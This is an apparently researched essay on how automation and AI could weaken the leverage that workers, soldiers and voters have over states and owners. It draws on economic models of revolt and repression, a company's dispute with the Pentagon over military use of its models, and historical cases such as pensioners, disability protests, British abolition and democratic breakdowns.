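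Von Knebel expects automation to weaken military service as a source of rights, because a state that fights with drones doesn't need to reward people for serving. Automation could also remove the advantage democracies have had in war from having more motivated soldiers. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace military personnel entirely in the near term. The need to pay for wars through taxes might also continue to give citizens some influence, though less in a state that relies on AI revenue.

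Autonomous weapons could also spread to rebels and other groups outside the state, in what one scholar has called a "Third Drone Age." Governments might then have reason again to keep their people content. But as von Knebel points out, this spread would also arm anyone who wanted to do harm. It would give power to whoever had the weapons, and they might have no interest in helping people whom automated hiring had shut out of work.

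### What still needs people

Machines that can fight without a pilot still need people to support them. In 2011, the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including crews, mechanics and the analysts who watched its video. AI can now do much of the analysts' work, but people still have to repair the aircraft, move fuel and ammunition, guard the bases and make the parts. Commanders also have to decide what to use the machines for. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* accepts that autonomous forces would need supply chains, maintenance and organization, but argues that a government that needs far fewer people for surveillance, policing and war has fewer people whose refusal can constrain it.

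Some of the people who support the machines could be very hard to replace at short notice. Mechanics who refused to service a fleet of drones might ground it within days, much as a few crane technicians could close an automated port. But a government can pay a small group well, choose its members for loyalty and keep them away from the public. A mechanic would also be far from the violence and may not know where a drone is going, whereas a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see the people in it.

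The United States is reorganizing its forces around such weapons. In September 2026 the Pentagon set out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance robotic and autonomous systems across the armed services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will have its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo dated November 30 sets a target for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plans show where the Pentagon is investing but not how many fewer soldiers it will eventually need.

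International rules are developing more slowly. On November 21, 2026, countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves the question open (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The talks take place under a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet in wide use (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

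Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might preserve little of the leverage that soldiers have had. Much of the debate is about keeping a human in control of decisions to kill. A rule that one officer must approve every strike could prevent terrible mistakes and would give that officer a chance to refuse, but a government could choose an officer who would approve everything. An army of 100,000 limits its government because so many people would have to agree to an abuse, and a rule about human control doesn't require many people.

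### Can a company refuse in a soldier's place?

If AI systems do the work of soldiers and analysts, the companies that make them might be able to refuse instead. Anthropic, for example, sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

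Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

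A company's refusal could be more powerful than a soldier's in one respect. If a government relied on a single company's AI for most of its intelligence work, that company could withdraw the equivalent of thousands of analysts at once. Soldiers struggle to refuse together because they have to find one another and overcome their fear, which the AI analysts would not need to do.

But the government can turn to another supplier, just as the Chinese government turned to other commanders in 1989. A company that refuses also loses business to rivals that don't. Companies could avoid undercutting one another if they all insisted on the same limits, but they might then face accusations of illegal collusion. A government could also develop its own models, at greater cost.

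A soldier can also judge a particular order when it is given, whereas a company usually has to set its limits in advance and may never learn how a customer uses its system in a secret operation. The closest substitute would be a model trained to refuse certain orders, since the refusal would happen when the order was given. The appeals court's reasoning makes this harder to rely on. If a company's influence over its models counts as a security risk, then the better a built-in refusal works, the more reason a government has to reject the model or demand a version without it.

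A supplier's refusal also gives leverage to its executives and owners, who don't have to use it for anyone else. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Applicants shut out of work by automated hiring would need a company to refuse on their behalf, but the companies that sell hiring software profit from the practice that harms those applicants.

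## How the threat of revolt wins concessions and what automation does to it

Strikes, tax resistance and refusal to follow orders work by withholding something a state or firm needs. A revolt threatens what the powerful already have, so it can frighten even rulers who need very little from their people. Oman's rulers could live on oil revenue, for example, but a rebellion still pushed them to build schools and clinics.

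Economists have modeled the threat of revolt for decades, and some now study how automation affects it. In the most detailed of these models, automation makes revolt more likely, but rulers respond with repression, so people lose leverage.

### When revolt pays

During the nineteenth century, the elites of most Western countries gave the vote to poorer men, who could then use it to tax them. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites did this to avoid revolution.

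In their model a rich minority rules a poor majority. If the poor revolt they always win, but the fighting permanently destroys part of the economy. The poor share what remains and the rich get nothing. Acemoglu's MIT lectures, *14.773 Political Economy of Institutions and Development* (2024), derive a simple condition for when revolt pays. Let s be the rich's share of income and d the share of income that a revolt would destroy. The poor receive 1 − s if they submit and 1 − d if they revolt, so they gain from revolt when

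s > d.

Suppose total income is 100, the rich receive 40 and a revolt would destroy 30. The poor get 60 if they submit and 70 if they revolt, so their threat is credible and the rich have to offer them something.

The model leaves out the difficulty of getting people to take part in a revolt. It treats the poor as a single player, on the grounds that they could deny the gains to anyone who stayed home.

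### Why promises are not enough

The poor are usually too disorganized to revolt, and opportunities come only now and then. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, point to recessions, when people have less to lose by revolting. Rulers can hand out money at such moments, but everyone knows they will want to stop once the danger has passed. Soldiers who are promised a reward after a war face the same commitment problem.

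Suppose an opening comes in one year out of ten, and people value income next year at 95% of income this year. The rulers pay an amount T in each dangerous year and nothing in the others. To people deciding whether to revolt in a dangerous year, this is worth as much as a steady income of

60 + (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) × T = 60 + 0.145T.

Even if the rich gave up their whole income of 40 in every dangerous year, the arrangement would be worth only 65.8 a year to the poor, less than the 70 they would get from revolt. The vote solves this problem by letting the majority tax the rich in quiet years too. If voters took 15 from the rich every year, the poor would have 75 and would not revolt. The rich would keep 25, which is better than losing everything in a revolt.

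If chances to revolt came every other year instead, a payment of 20 in each of those years would be worth 70.5 to the public, just enough to prevent a revolt. The rich would pay about 10 a year on average and would not have to give anyone the vote. So a public that can often threaten its rulers is less likely to win voting rights, because it can trust that the payments will continue. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. German men could already vote, though only for a weak parliament.

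Rulers can credibly promise somewhat more if they expect people to punish a broken promise by revolting at the next chance. Acemoglu's lectures show that this helps only up to a point, because people may not get another chance to revolt for years. A promise of a permanent basic income would have the same weakness if the people making it expected AI to protect them from any future revolt.

Britain fits the theory fairly well. It extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, though the First World War may explain much of that increase. Income inequality rose until about 1871 and then fell sharply by 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also helped to extend the vote, but they consider the threat of revolution the main reason poorer people got it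 in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. In his lectures, Acemoglu is more cautious about the statistical evidence, saying that some of it fits the theory but much work remains to be done.

### A larger grievance and a weaker threat

Automation can raise the rich's share of income, because more income goes to whoever owns the machines. In this model, a larger share for the rich makes revolt more attractive. The rulers can respond by making revolt more destructive or harder to win, and the example represents either response as a rise in the share of income that revolt destroys.

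| | Before | After automation | After automation and stronger repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of the rich | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Income that revolt would destroy | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Income of the poor if they submit | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Income of the poor if they revolt | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Gain from revolt | 10 | 50 | −10 |

Automation has doubled the rich's share from 40 to 80, which gives the poor twice as much to complain about. On its own, this would have raised their gain from revolt from 10 to 50. Revolt would now leave them worse off only because repression has made it more destructive. Repression had to be much stronger than before to remove the threat, because revolt must now destroy more than 80 to deter the poor, up from 40.

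Economic growth would not change this result, because only the shares matter. If total income were 1,000, the poor would have 200 by submitting and 100 by revolting. They would be much richer than before automation but still unable to force a remedy.

Acemoglu's lectures treat repression as a separate choice, which prevents revolt but lowers everyone's income. The rich compare that loss with what they would lose under democracy. A poor majority would tax more in a more unequal society, so the rich there will give up more income to prevent revolt. Democracy emerges at middling levels of inequality, because the poor have too little to gain from revolt in a fairly equal society and the rich would rather use repression than share power in a very unequal one. Automation could push a society out of that middle range by increasing inequality.

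### Garfinkel's forecast

Ben Garfinkel applied this reasoning to full automation in his February 2021 essay *Is democracy a fad?* For about five thousand years nearly all states were dictatorships, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred years. Garfinkel suggests that industrialization made elites less afraid of democracy and more afraid of refusing it. Voters can easily divide up a landlord's fields, but dividing up a car factory would wreck it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gain from some things voters want, such as schools. Meanwhile, people who had moved to cities could gather in crowds, and armies needed them as soldiers.

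Full automation could reverse most of this. Going on strike or refusing conscription would achieve nothing, and machines might suppress protests better than people can. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because most people would depend on welfare payments, nobody could claim to have earned a fortune by working, and redistribution would no longer make workers more productive. Garfinkel calls the present a valley between industrialization and automation, where conditions happen to suit democracy.

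In the essay, Garfinkel first gave an 80% chance that in a thousand years a substantially smaller share of people than today will live in a democracy, assuming that at least a million people still exist then and still largely govern themselves. After readers commented, Garfinkel lowered this to 65% and called it a "mostly made-up credence."

The forecast rests mainly on how rare democracy has been, and only partly on the theory. Garfinkel warns that theories of democratization are very hard to confirm and that the stories about automation might be nonsense. For instance, industrialization can't explain why India has long been a democracy and China has not. Automation could also help democracy. If everyone were extremely rich, elites might not mind giving up half their wealth. Machines that counted votes and enforced the law could protect elections from interference, though they could protect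 a dictatorship equally well.

One commenter read the historical record differently, pointing out that many hunter-gatherers made decisions by consensus, which would make dictatorship the exception over the whole of human history. But other research suggests that prehistoric societies were often less equal than this implies.

### Automation when workers can revolt

In Garfinkel's essay, people who live on welfare have more reason to demand redistribution but less power to force it. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, combine a model of automation with a model of revolt, which makes it possible to ask which effect is stronger. They know of no earlier economic analysis that does this.

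The model contains workers, who live on wages, and capitalists, who own the machines. Production consists of many tasks, and either a worker or a machine can do each one. After wages are set, some workers get a chance to revolt. If enough of them join, the revolt succeeds and the capitalists lose everything. Nobody knows exactly how many it will take, so each worker has to judge how strong the regime is and guess what the others will do.

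A worker who stays home keeps the wage w. One who joins gives up the wage but gains a reward b if the revolt succeeds. Consider a worker who is exactly undecided. From that worker's point of view, any turnout from nobody to everybody is equally likely. A higher wage means the worker must be surer of success before joining, so only weaker regimes fall. The regime's chance of surviving turns out to be

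w / b.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the reward, b, grows in proportion to the owners' income per worker. The regime's survival then depends on how wages compare with income from capital. If b is four times the owners' income per worker, for example, the regime survives with a probability equal to total wages divided by four times the owners' income. Automation lowers total wages and raises the owners' income, and both changes make a successful revolt more likely.

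### Why firms automate too much for their own good

Each firm chooses between machines and workers by comparing their costs. It ignores the chance of revolt because its own choice has almost no effect on that chance. But the choices of all firms together can make revolt much more likely.

The following table shows a simple case of the model, in which machines and workers can each do 100 units of work and b is four times the owners' income per worker.

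| Who decides | Tasks automated | Output | Wages | Owners' income if they survive | Chance of survival | Owners' expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state protecting owners from revolt | 22% | 169 | 132 | 37 | 90% | 33 |
| Competing firms | 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Owners who ignore revolt | 78% | 169 | 37 | 132 | 7% | 9 |

Output is highest when firms compete. Owners acting together would automate more than competing firms do if they didn't fear revolt, because they would accept a smaller output in return for a much larger share of it. Once they take revolt into account, they want less automation than the market produces. A state acting for the owners, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a capitalist state, would limit automation to 22% of tasks if it had no other way to prevent revolt.

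That level of automation also gives workers the highest wages. Each increase in the owners' income makes revolt more rewarding by the same proportion, which cancels out the owners' gain and leaves only the effect on wages. This result assumes that the reward for revolt rises in exact proportion to the owners' income. If it rose less than that, owners would want somewhat more automation.

Rulers have sometimes blocked machines for this reason. Acemoglu and colleagues retell the story of the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, saying "you must let me feed my poor commons." Elizabeth I turned down a knitting machine because she thought it would ruin her subjects.

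This reasoning applies to structural AI harms, such as those from automated screening of job applicants. An employer that gave it up while others kept it would be at a disadvantage, but all employers might be safer if none of them used it. If the rejected applicants were numerous and angry enough, even a government that cared only about employers could require every employer to use human review, and the applicants would get their remedy even though nobody needed their work.

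### Redistribution or repression

The owners' state has two other ways to prevent revolt. It can tax everyone and spend the money on public services that workers lose if they revolt. Or it can use repression, which cuts the chance of a successful revolt to a small fixed number and costs the owners a fixed share of output.

In the same example, suppose that each unit of tax revenue provides services worth three units to workers, and that repression costs 60% of output and fails 5% of the time. The table compares the two policies before and after the stock of machines quadruples. In every case, the state chooses the tax rate and automation level that are best for the owners.

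| | 100 machines, redistribution | 100 machines, repression | 400 machines, redistribution | 400 machines, repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 40% | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Output | 196 | 123 | 494 | 427 |
| Tax rate for redistribution | 37% | none | 45% | none |
| Chance of survival | 94% | 95% | 51% | 95% |
| Owners' expected income | 46 | 41 | 102 | 155 |

The owners do slightly better by sharing when there are 100 machines, but much better by using force when there are 400. Redistribution has become more expensive and less effective, because wages now give workers little reason to stay loyal and they would gain more by seizing the owners' wealth. Repression still costs 60% of output and works 95% of the time. If it cost only 30% of output, the owners would choose it even with 100 machines.

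Acemoglu and colleagues call automation and repression complements, meaning that each makes the other more attractive. More automation makes workers' loyalty more expensive to buy, so owners turn to force. Once force protects them, owners no longer have to worry that low wages will provoke revolt, so they automate more. They do so even past the point where automation reduces output, as the first repression column shows. The paper's main result still holds if automation never exceeds the level that maximizes output.

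If owners in the model can save and buy more machines, a society can begin with redistribution and switch to repression later. In the long run, with nearly everything automated, the tax rate under redistribution approaches 50%. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the society ends in repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very costly. They reach the same conclusion when firms can also invent new tasks for people to do.

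Some of this follows from the model's assumptions. Repression works equally well however poor and angry people become, and it doesn't depend on whether soldiers obey orders, although real rulers have relied heavily on their obedience. The model also excludes threats weak enough for redistribution to end them completely, in which case owners might well prefer to share. Without those cases, permanent redistribution is possible only if repression costs about half of output or more, or fails very often. However, the assumption about public services favors redistribution, since it requires each unit of spending to be worth more than two units to workers.

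The model also leaves out the possibility that AI makes repression easier. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI surveillance as a reason to expect this, and easier repression would strengthen their conclusion.

### When owners would overthrow a democracy

In an extension, workers already have the vote. They tax as heavily as they can, limited by how easily owners can hide their wealth or move it abroad. The owners can accept the tax or stage a coup and rule by force. The coup costs them the same share of output as repression does.

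Suppose repression costs 30% of output and fails 5% of the time. When nearly all income comes from machines, owners who seize power can expect to keep

0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%

of output. They prefer a coup if a democracy can tax them at more than 33.5%. With repression costing 60% of output, they would tolerate a tax of up to 62%.

Owners will tolerate a higher tax than this while machines are scarcer. They pay for repression out of their own income, and it takes a larger share of that income when much of the output still goes to wages. As automation proceeds, that share falls, so a tax they once accepted can become a reason for a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in 2001 that redistribution gives elites a motive to overthrow democracy and that very unequal societies may alternate between democracy and dictatorship.

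The democracies best able to make owners pay for a remedy would therefore face the greatest risk of a coup by those owners. But the extension assumes that owners can act together, that repression is the only cost of seizing power, and that voters always demand the highest possible tax. Voters who expected a coup might settle for less. Owners can also use lobbying and campaign money to lower their taxes, a possibility that Acemoglu and colleagues leave for future work. Lower taxes would make a coup unnecessary but could also block the remedy. Established democracies have rarely fallen to coups, which the model is not meant to explain.

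### Two ways to lose leverage

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, argue that people lose influence as institutions stop needing them. In *Automation and Repression*, by contrast, workers' leverage comes entirely from the possibility that they will seize what the owners have, and it grows as the owners become richer. The need for their labor gives them no leverage, because the workers who get a chance to revolt are so few compared with the whole workforce that production continues without them.

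In the refusal test, automation raises both p, the chance that people act, and L, the damage they would do. A powerholder who can't repress them therefore has more reason to concede. Limits on surveillance and automated policing would then do more than protecting jobs to preserve people's power to force a remedy. Under the simple account, such limits would help much less, because a strike would do little damage anyway.

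This is compatible with the simple account, because the two describe different kinds of leverage, and automation could weaken both. The revolt model also assumes that a regime collapses if every worker turns against it, so revolt would be certain to succeed if there were no wages and no repression. But an uprising against automated police might fail however many people joined, and workers who were no longer needed would then be much closer to powerless.

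Even a credible threat of revolt may not lead a government to correct a particular harm. Workers in the model care only about their income and the public services they receive, so the government could avert a revolt by paying the rejected applicants enough, while leaving the hiring software in place.

### Voters who choose less automation

A majority that can vote may not need to threaten revolt to win concessions. In *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025) model automation as something households vote on. Each household's preference depends on how much of its income comes from work and how much from capital.

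Suppose the next step in automation would cut wages by 5% and raise income from capital by 10%. In an economy where wages are 60 and capital income is 40, total income would rise by 1, because capital income would rise by 4 and wages would fall by 3. But a typical household that gets 90 from work and 10 from capital would lose 4.5 in wages and gain 1 from capital. If most households are like this one, they vote against the step even though it would raise total income.

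Jacobs and Zamparelli find that when wealth is more concentrated than labor, one person, one vote produces less automation than the market does. Allocating votes in proportion to wealth could produce too much automation. The more concentrated wealth is, the more the outcomes of the two systems differ. Under conditions they consider plausible, the market automates more than is best for society, so voters who slow automation are not necessarily making a mistake. When they fit the model to US data, labor's share of income depends heavily on the political system.

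In this model of democratic correction, voters see that automation is hurting them and restrain it for every firm at once, without striking or revolting. This works as long as their votes decide policy. Jacobs and Zamparelli assume this when they use the median voter theorem, a standard result, to turn voters' preferences into a decision.

Another model in Acemoglu's lectures shows how votes could stop deciding policy while elections continue. A small elite can spend money on political influence, and each member has a lot to gain from it. Ordinary citizens are so numerous that each gains too little to make such spending worthwhile. When democracy gives citizens an advantage, the elite spends just enough more to cancel it, and gets its way as often as it did under dictatorship. This result holds only if money buys as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If democratic rules limit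 the influence money can buy, the elite loses more often.

### What data could test the models

Many studies link automation to unrest or discontent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research connecting threshing machines to England's Swing Riots of 1830, and labor-saving farm technology to land conflicts in Brazil since the mid-1990s. In the United States and Western Europe, people who lose out to new technology tend to turn against the political status quo. These findings support the claim that automation makes people more willing to challenge those in power, although voting for an outsider is far from revolt.

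There is less evidence on how governments respond. When Mexican miners feared that machines would replace them, the state repressed them. American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers, and Brazil combined repression with redistribution. These cases show that governments have used both repression and compensation, but not that more automation makes them choose repression. Testing that would require records of automation, protests, social spending and police budgets for many places over many years. Because governments buy surveillance where they already expect trouble, it would also require a change in how easily they can repress people that was unrelated to unrest, such as a court ruling against facial recognition.

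Researchers could use the same records to help decide between the two accounts of lost leverage by comparing two regions with similar policing, one of which automates much faster. If people lose leverage because employers and the state no longer need them, protesters in the faster region should win less. If the revolt model is right, that region should see more unrest and, where repression is expensive, larger concessions.

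In the voting model, only people who vote can restrain automation, so it matters whether people who lose work to machines keep voting. If they stayed home, the typical voter would own more capital and would want more automation. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compares how automation and import competition affected turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016. Because the two reduced incomes by similar amounts, the comparison can help separate the effect of losing money from the effect of losing work to a machine.

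## Voting power that does not rest on economic value

People who lose their jobs to machines can still vote, and their votes count as much as anyone else's. Many who expect democracy to survive AI rely on this fact. A majority could tax or regulate AI companies even if a strike by its members would do no damage.

### What a majority could do

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply to Kulveit and colleagues that mass unemployment would create mass demand for redistribution. Voters don't want to starve, and if AI displaced most workers, the people asking for help would be a majority rather than a poor minority.

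The argument that voting power need not rest on economic value relies partly on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power and must keep enough supporters to do so. Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend in a country of 100 people. A dictator who needs five supporters can give them 20 each, while an elected leader who needs 51 can give them only about two each. If either leader could instead spend the money on clean water worth five units to each person, the dictator's supporters would prefer the cash and the elected leader's the water. The elected leader therefore has a reason to provide the water whether or not the 51 supporters have jobs.

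On this view, concentrated ownership could even make AI easier to control. Goldstein and Salib argue that if one private company owned all AI labor, voters would find it politically easy to expropriate or heavily regulate the company, because its owners would have so few votes.

The refusal test can include the risk of losing an election. After AI weakened the applicants' strike, officials refused because the strike's expected damage was 5 and the remedy cost 10. Suppose they value staying in office at 30, and refusing makes them 20 percentage points more likely to lose it. That adds 6 to their expected loss from refusing, bringing it to 11, so they concede. If the strike could do no damage, they would concede only if refusing raised their chance of defeat by more than 33 points.

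Voting also suits harms that have no culprit. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters only have to see that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, without knowing the best policy. AI might help voters see when things are going badly. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved participants' accuracy about as much as an ordinary internet search did.

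A new government would still have to find the systems responsible. *How to Count AIs*, by Goldstein, Salib and the law professor Yonathan Arbel, proposes that AI agents act through registered companies with identifiable human owners. Voters could then ban AI from critical sectors, or allow these companies to grow only if they had proved trustworthy.

### The butcher's kindness

A 2023 forum post, *The benevolence of the butcher*, doubts that the owners of automated labor would keep paying a tax on AI to support everyone else. In its scenario, about 10,000 people own all the automated labor and trade only with one another. The post argues that once owners need neither workers nor customers, the tax would depend on their benevolence. The title comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence.

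Readers objected that states collect taxes by threatening force, so an owner's kindness does not matter. Owners also rely on other people, since a share certificate has value only if police and courts will enforce it.

This is a good answer as long as the machines that enforce the law obey an elected government that is willing to leave office. Selectorate theory needs the same assumption, because a leader has to please 51 people only if losing their votes means losing power.

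People whose right to vote is secure don't always tax the rich heavily. Goldstein and Salib say tax rates on the highest earners are "durably high" in liberal societies. But the top US income tax rate fell steeply after the 1950s, even though Americans kept the vote.

Equal votes could also lose their value if AI systems got the vote. Goldstein and Salib warn that AI voters would be cheap to produce and easy to tune to their makers' preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power could in effect buy elections. They suggest excluding AI systems that only serve particular people, or capping AI's share of the total vote.

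### Pensioners

Pensioners show how much people who no longer work can win by voting. *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (Vlandas, 2023) describes them as a group outside the labor market who live mostly on state pensions and assets. They vote at high rates and punish governments that threaten their pensions.

Britain's "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth, or 2.5%. It has largely protected pensions through two decades in which, according to Vlandas, the economy performed disappointingly and the country invested too little in areas such as education. Nearly 70% of voters over 70 chose the governing Conservatives in 2019, while 56% of those aged 18 to 24 chose Labour.

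Richer democracies with more old people tend to spend more on pensions and less on education and childcare, although the higher pension spending partly reflects the number of pensioners and doesn't always mean a larger pension for each. Pensioners therefore win more than their economic contribution would predict, mostly with their own votes. But workers pay for much of what pensioners win and expect to retire one day themselves, and many people think pensioners have earned their income by working. In a fully automated economy, people too young to have worked before automation could not make that claim.

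Vlandas's research also suggests which harms such voters would correct. In a study of 65 elections in more than 25 countries, Vlandas and Abel Bojar found that pensioners were less likely to support a government that allowed high inflation but did not punish one for high unemployment. If most people lived on payments from the state, they might defend those payments and overlook harms that did not affect their own income. Applicants rejected by automated hiring, for example, would need votes from people who no longer apply for jobs.

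### Disabled people

In 1973 the United States banned discrimination against disabled people in programs that receive federal money. Almost four years later, the government still had not issued the rules needed to enforce the ban. In April 1977 disabled protesters occupied federal offices in several cities.

In Washington, officials refused to let food in, and the protesters left after about 28 hours. In San Francisco, around 150 people stayed for more than three weeks. The Black Panther Party brought them hot meals, and when they sent a delegation to Washington to press the case, a machinists' union drove it around the city. The government signed the rules on April 28.

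The protesters made their demands hard to refuse by occupying a public building, not by withholding work. The police could hardly drag people in wheelchairs out of it without causing an outcry. Allies seem to have been necessary, because the occupation that had no food ended quickly. These allies supplied food and transport, but did not threaten to strike.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 extended disabled people's legal protections to cover private employers and businesses open to the public. That March, before it passed, dozens of activists left their wheelchairs and crutches at the foot of the Capitol and crawled up its steps. The final bill passed the House by 377 to 28 and the Senate by 91 to 6. Several of its main supporters in Congress were disabled or had disabled relatives. Its Senate sponsor, Tom Harkin, had a deaf brother.

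Disability can affect any family, so this movement had powerful allies that the rejected applicants may lack. The act's supporters also made an economic argument, and its text says that discrimination costs the country billions of dollars through "dependency and nonproductivity." If machines did all the work, excluding disabled people from jobs would no longer reduce production.

### Children

Children can't vote, and rich countries no longer want them to work. Their protection has depended on allies with leverage. Parents and reformers campaigned against child labor, and unions joined them partly because children's low pay pushed down adult wages. Governments built schools partly because they wanted capable workers and soldiers.

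Those allies have not protected children's income as well as pensioners have protected their own. In 2021 Congress temporarily increased the tax credit for families with children, and child poverty fell to 5.2%, by a measure that counts government benefits. Congress let the increase expire, and in 2022, with other pandemic aid also gone, the rate was 12.4%. People sympathized with children as much in 2022 as in 2021, and parents could still vote, but no large bloc of voters treated the credit as something a government must never cut.

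### British abolition

British abolition is a test of whether the public can force an expensive change on a wealthy industry mainly because it thinks the industry is wrong. Enslaved people had no vote in Britain, and most of the campaigners had nothing material to gain. Abolition doesn't show what happens to people whose work nobody wants, because plantation owners in the Caribbean badly needed the people they enslaved.

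Britain's Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1792. It banned the trade in 1807 and slavery itself, in most of the empire, in 1833. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for six decades. Seymour Drescher and others have shown that the sugar colonies were still valuable when Britain banned the trade, though some historians, following Eric Williams, argue that they were already in decline.

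The British campaign against slavery succeeded through leverage as well as moral conviction. Kaufmann and Pape attribute much of its success to religious voters and politicians whose support governments needed in a closely divided Parliament. As many as 60,000 enslaved people also took part in a revolt in Jamaica that began in December 1831, which made slavery look harder to maintain. An electoral reform in 1832 then removed many of the parliamentary seats that planters had relied on.

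Even so, Parliament paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved got no money, and most had to keep working for their former owners without pay until 1838. The powerful accepted this remedy partly because taxpayers covered much of its cost.

### Protected by other people's work

Pensioners, disabled people and children lived among a majority whose work was needed, so supporters of Kulveit and colleagues can argue that these groups depended on that majority's leverage. Full automation would remove that leverage for everyone at once.

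An undated essay, *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, applies the idea to workers as well. If every podcaster went on strike, nothing would happen. Services make up about 80% of France's economy, but workers in the other 20% can still paralyze the country, and the essay suggests that everyone else is free-riding on them. New jobs in entertainment or personal care could therefore keep people employed without giving them leverage.

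The essay admits that its prediction is hard to disprove, because it is consistent with democracies looking healthy until machines replace the last vital workers. It also cites pensioners as a reason the prediction might fail. They have power without having jobs, perhaps because the people with the jobs and the guns don't want chaos.

Recent French politics doesn't fit the free-riding idea very well. In early 2023 huge marches and strikes by workers who could stop the trains failed to keep the government from raising the pension age from 62 to 64. The Socialists won more in late 2025, when a government without a majority suspended the increase because it needed their votes in parliament and they could help to bring it down.

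The Kuwaiti state doesn't need its voters' work, because oil pays for the government and foreigners do most of the private sector's work. Kuwaiti citizens have elected a parliament since 1963, which has often used its powers to defend their subsidies and public jobs. But the emir suspended it in 1976, in 1986 and in May 2024 for up to four years. Voting won Kuwaitis costly benefits but did not protect the parliament that won them. However, Kuwait was never a full democracy, and its rulers never had to win an election to keep power.

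### How well rich democracies survive

Established democracies may be much sturdier. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They found that a democracy with an income below $1,000 per person could expect to last about eight years. No democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income above $6,055 per person in the prices they used, which was Argentina's level in 1975. In their view, democracy could begin for many reasons but survived where people were rich. They did not think that growth turned dictatorships into democracies.

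Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, reports a similar pattern over a longer period. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person and none in countries above $10,000.

Wealth may not cause democracy. In 2009 Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues found that the link between income and democracy disappeared after they accounted for historical differences between countries that could have produced both. But in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) found that income still predicted democracy between 1900 and 2017 after similar adjustments. He also found that inequality made democracy less likely, though the effect was weaker in richer countries.

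Boix notes that the rich countries that are not democracies are mostly oil exporters. Wealth has therefore done least for democracy in the countries where it depends least on people's work. The income threshold comes from countries that became rich by employing most of their adults, so a country made rich by machines might not get the same protection.

Boix's $10,000 threshold now looks less absolute. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates democracies, stopped counting Hungary as one in its 2020 report, when the country was well above that threshold. Hungary still held elections, so its democracy eroded gradually rather than ending in a coup. Boix cites three studies that find little sign of democratic reversals in developed countries overall.

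The record is worse worldwide. Von Knebel cites data listing 42 countries as becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a 2021 study that counted 36 recent breakdowns of democracies. The study found that once a democracy starts to decline, it has about a one in five chance of avoiding breakdown.

Marina Nord and colleagues found in *When autocratization is reversed* (2025) that 52% of declines in democracy since 1900 soon turned into improvements, as did 73% of those in the past 30 years. About 90% of these recoveries restored or surpassed the earlier level of democracy. These findings are consistent with the one-in-five figure because a country can lose its democracy and then regain it, and because the study also included declines in countries that were already autocracies.

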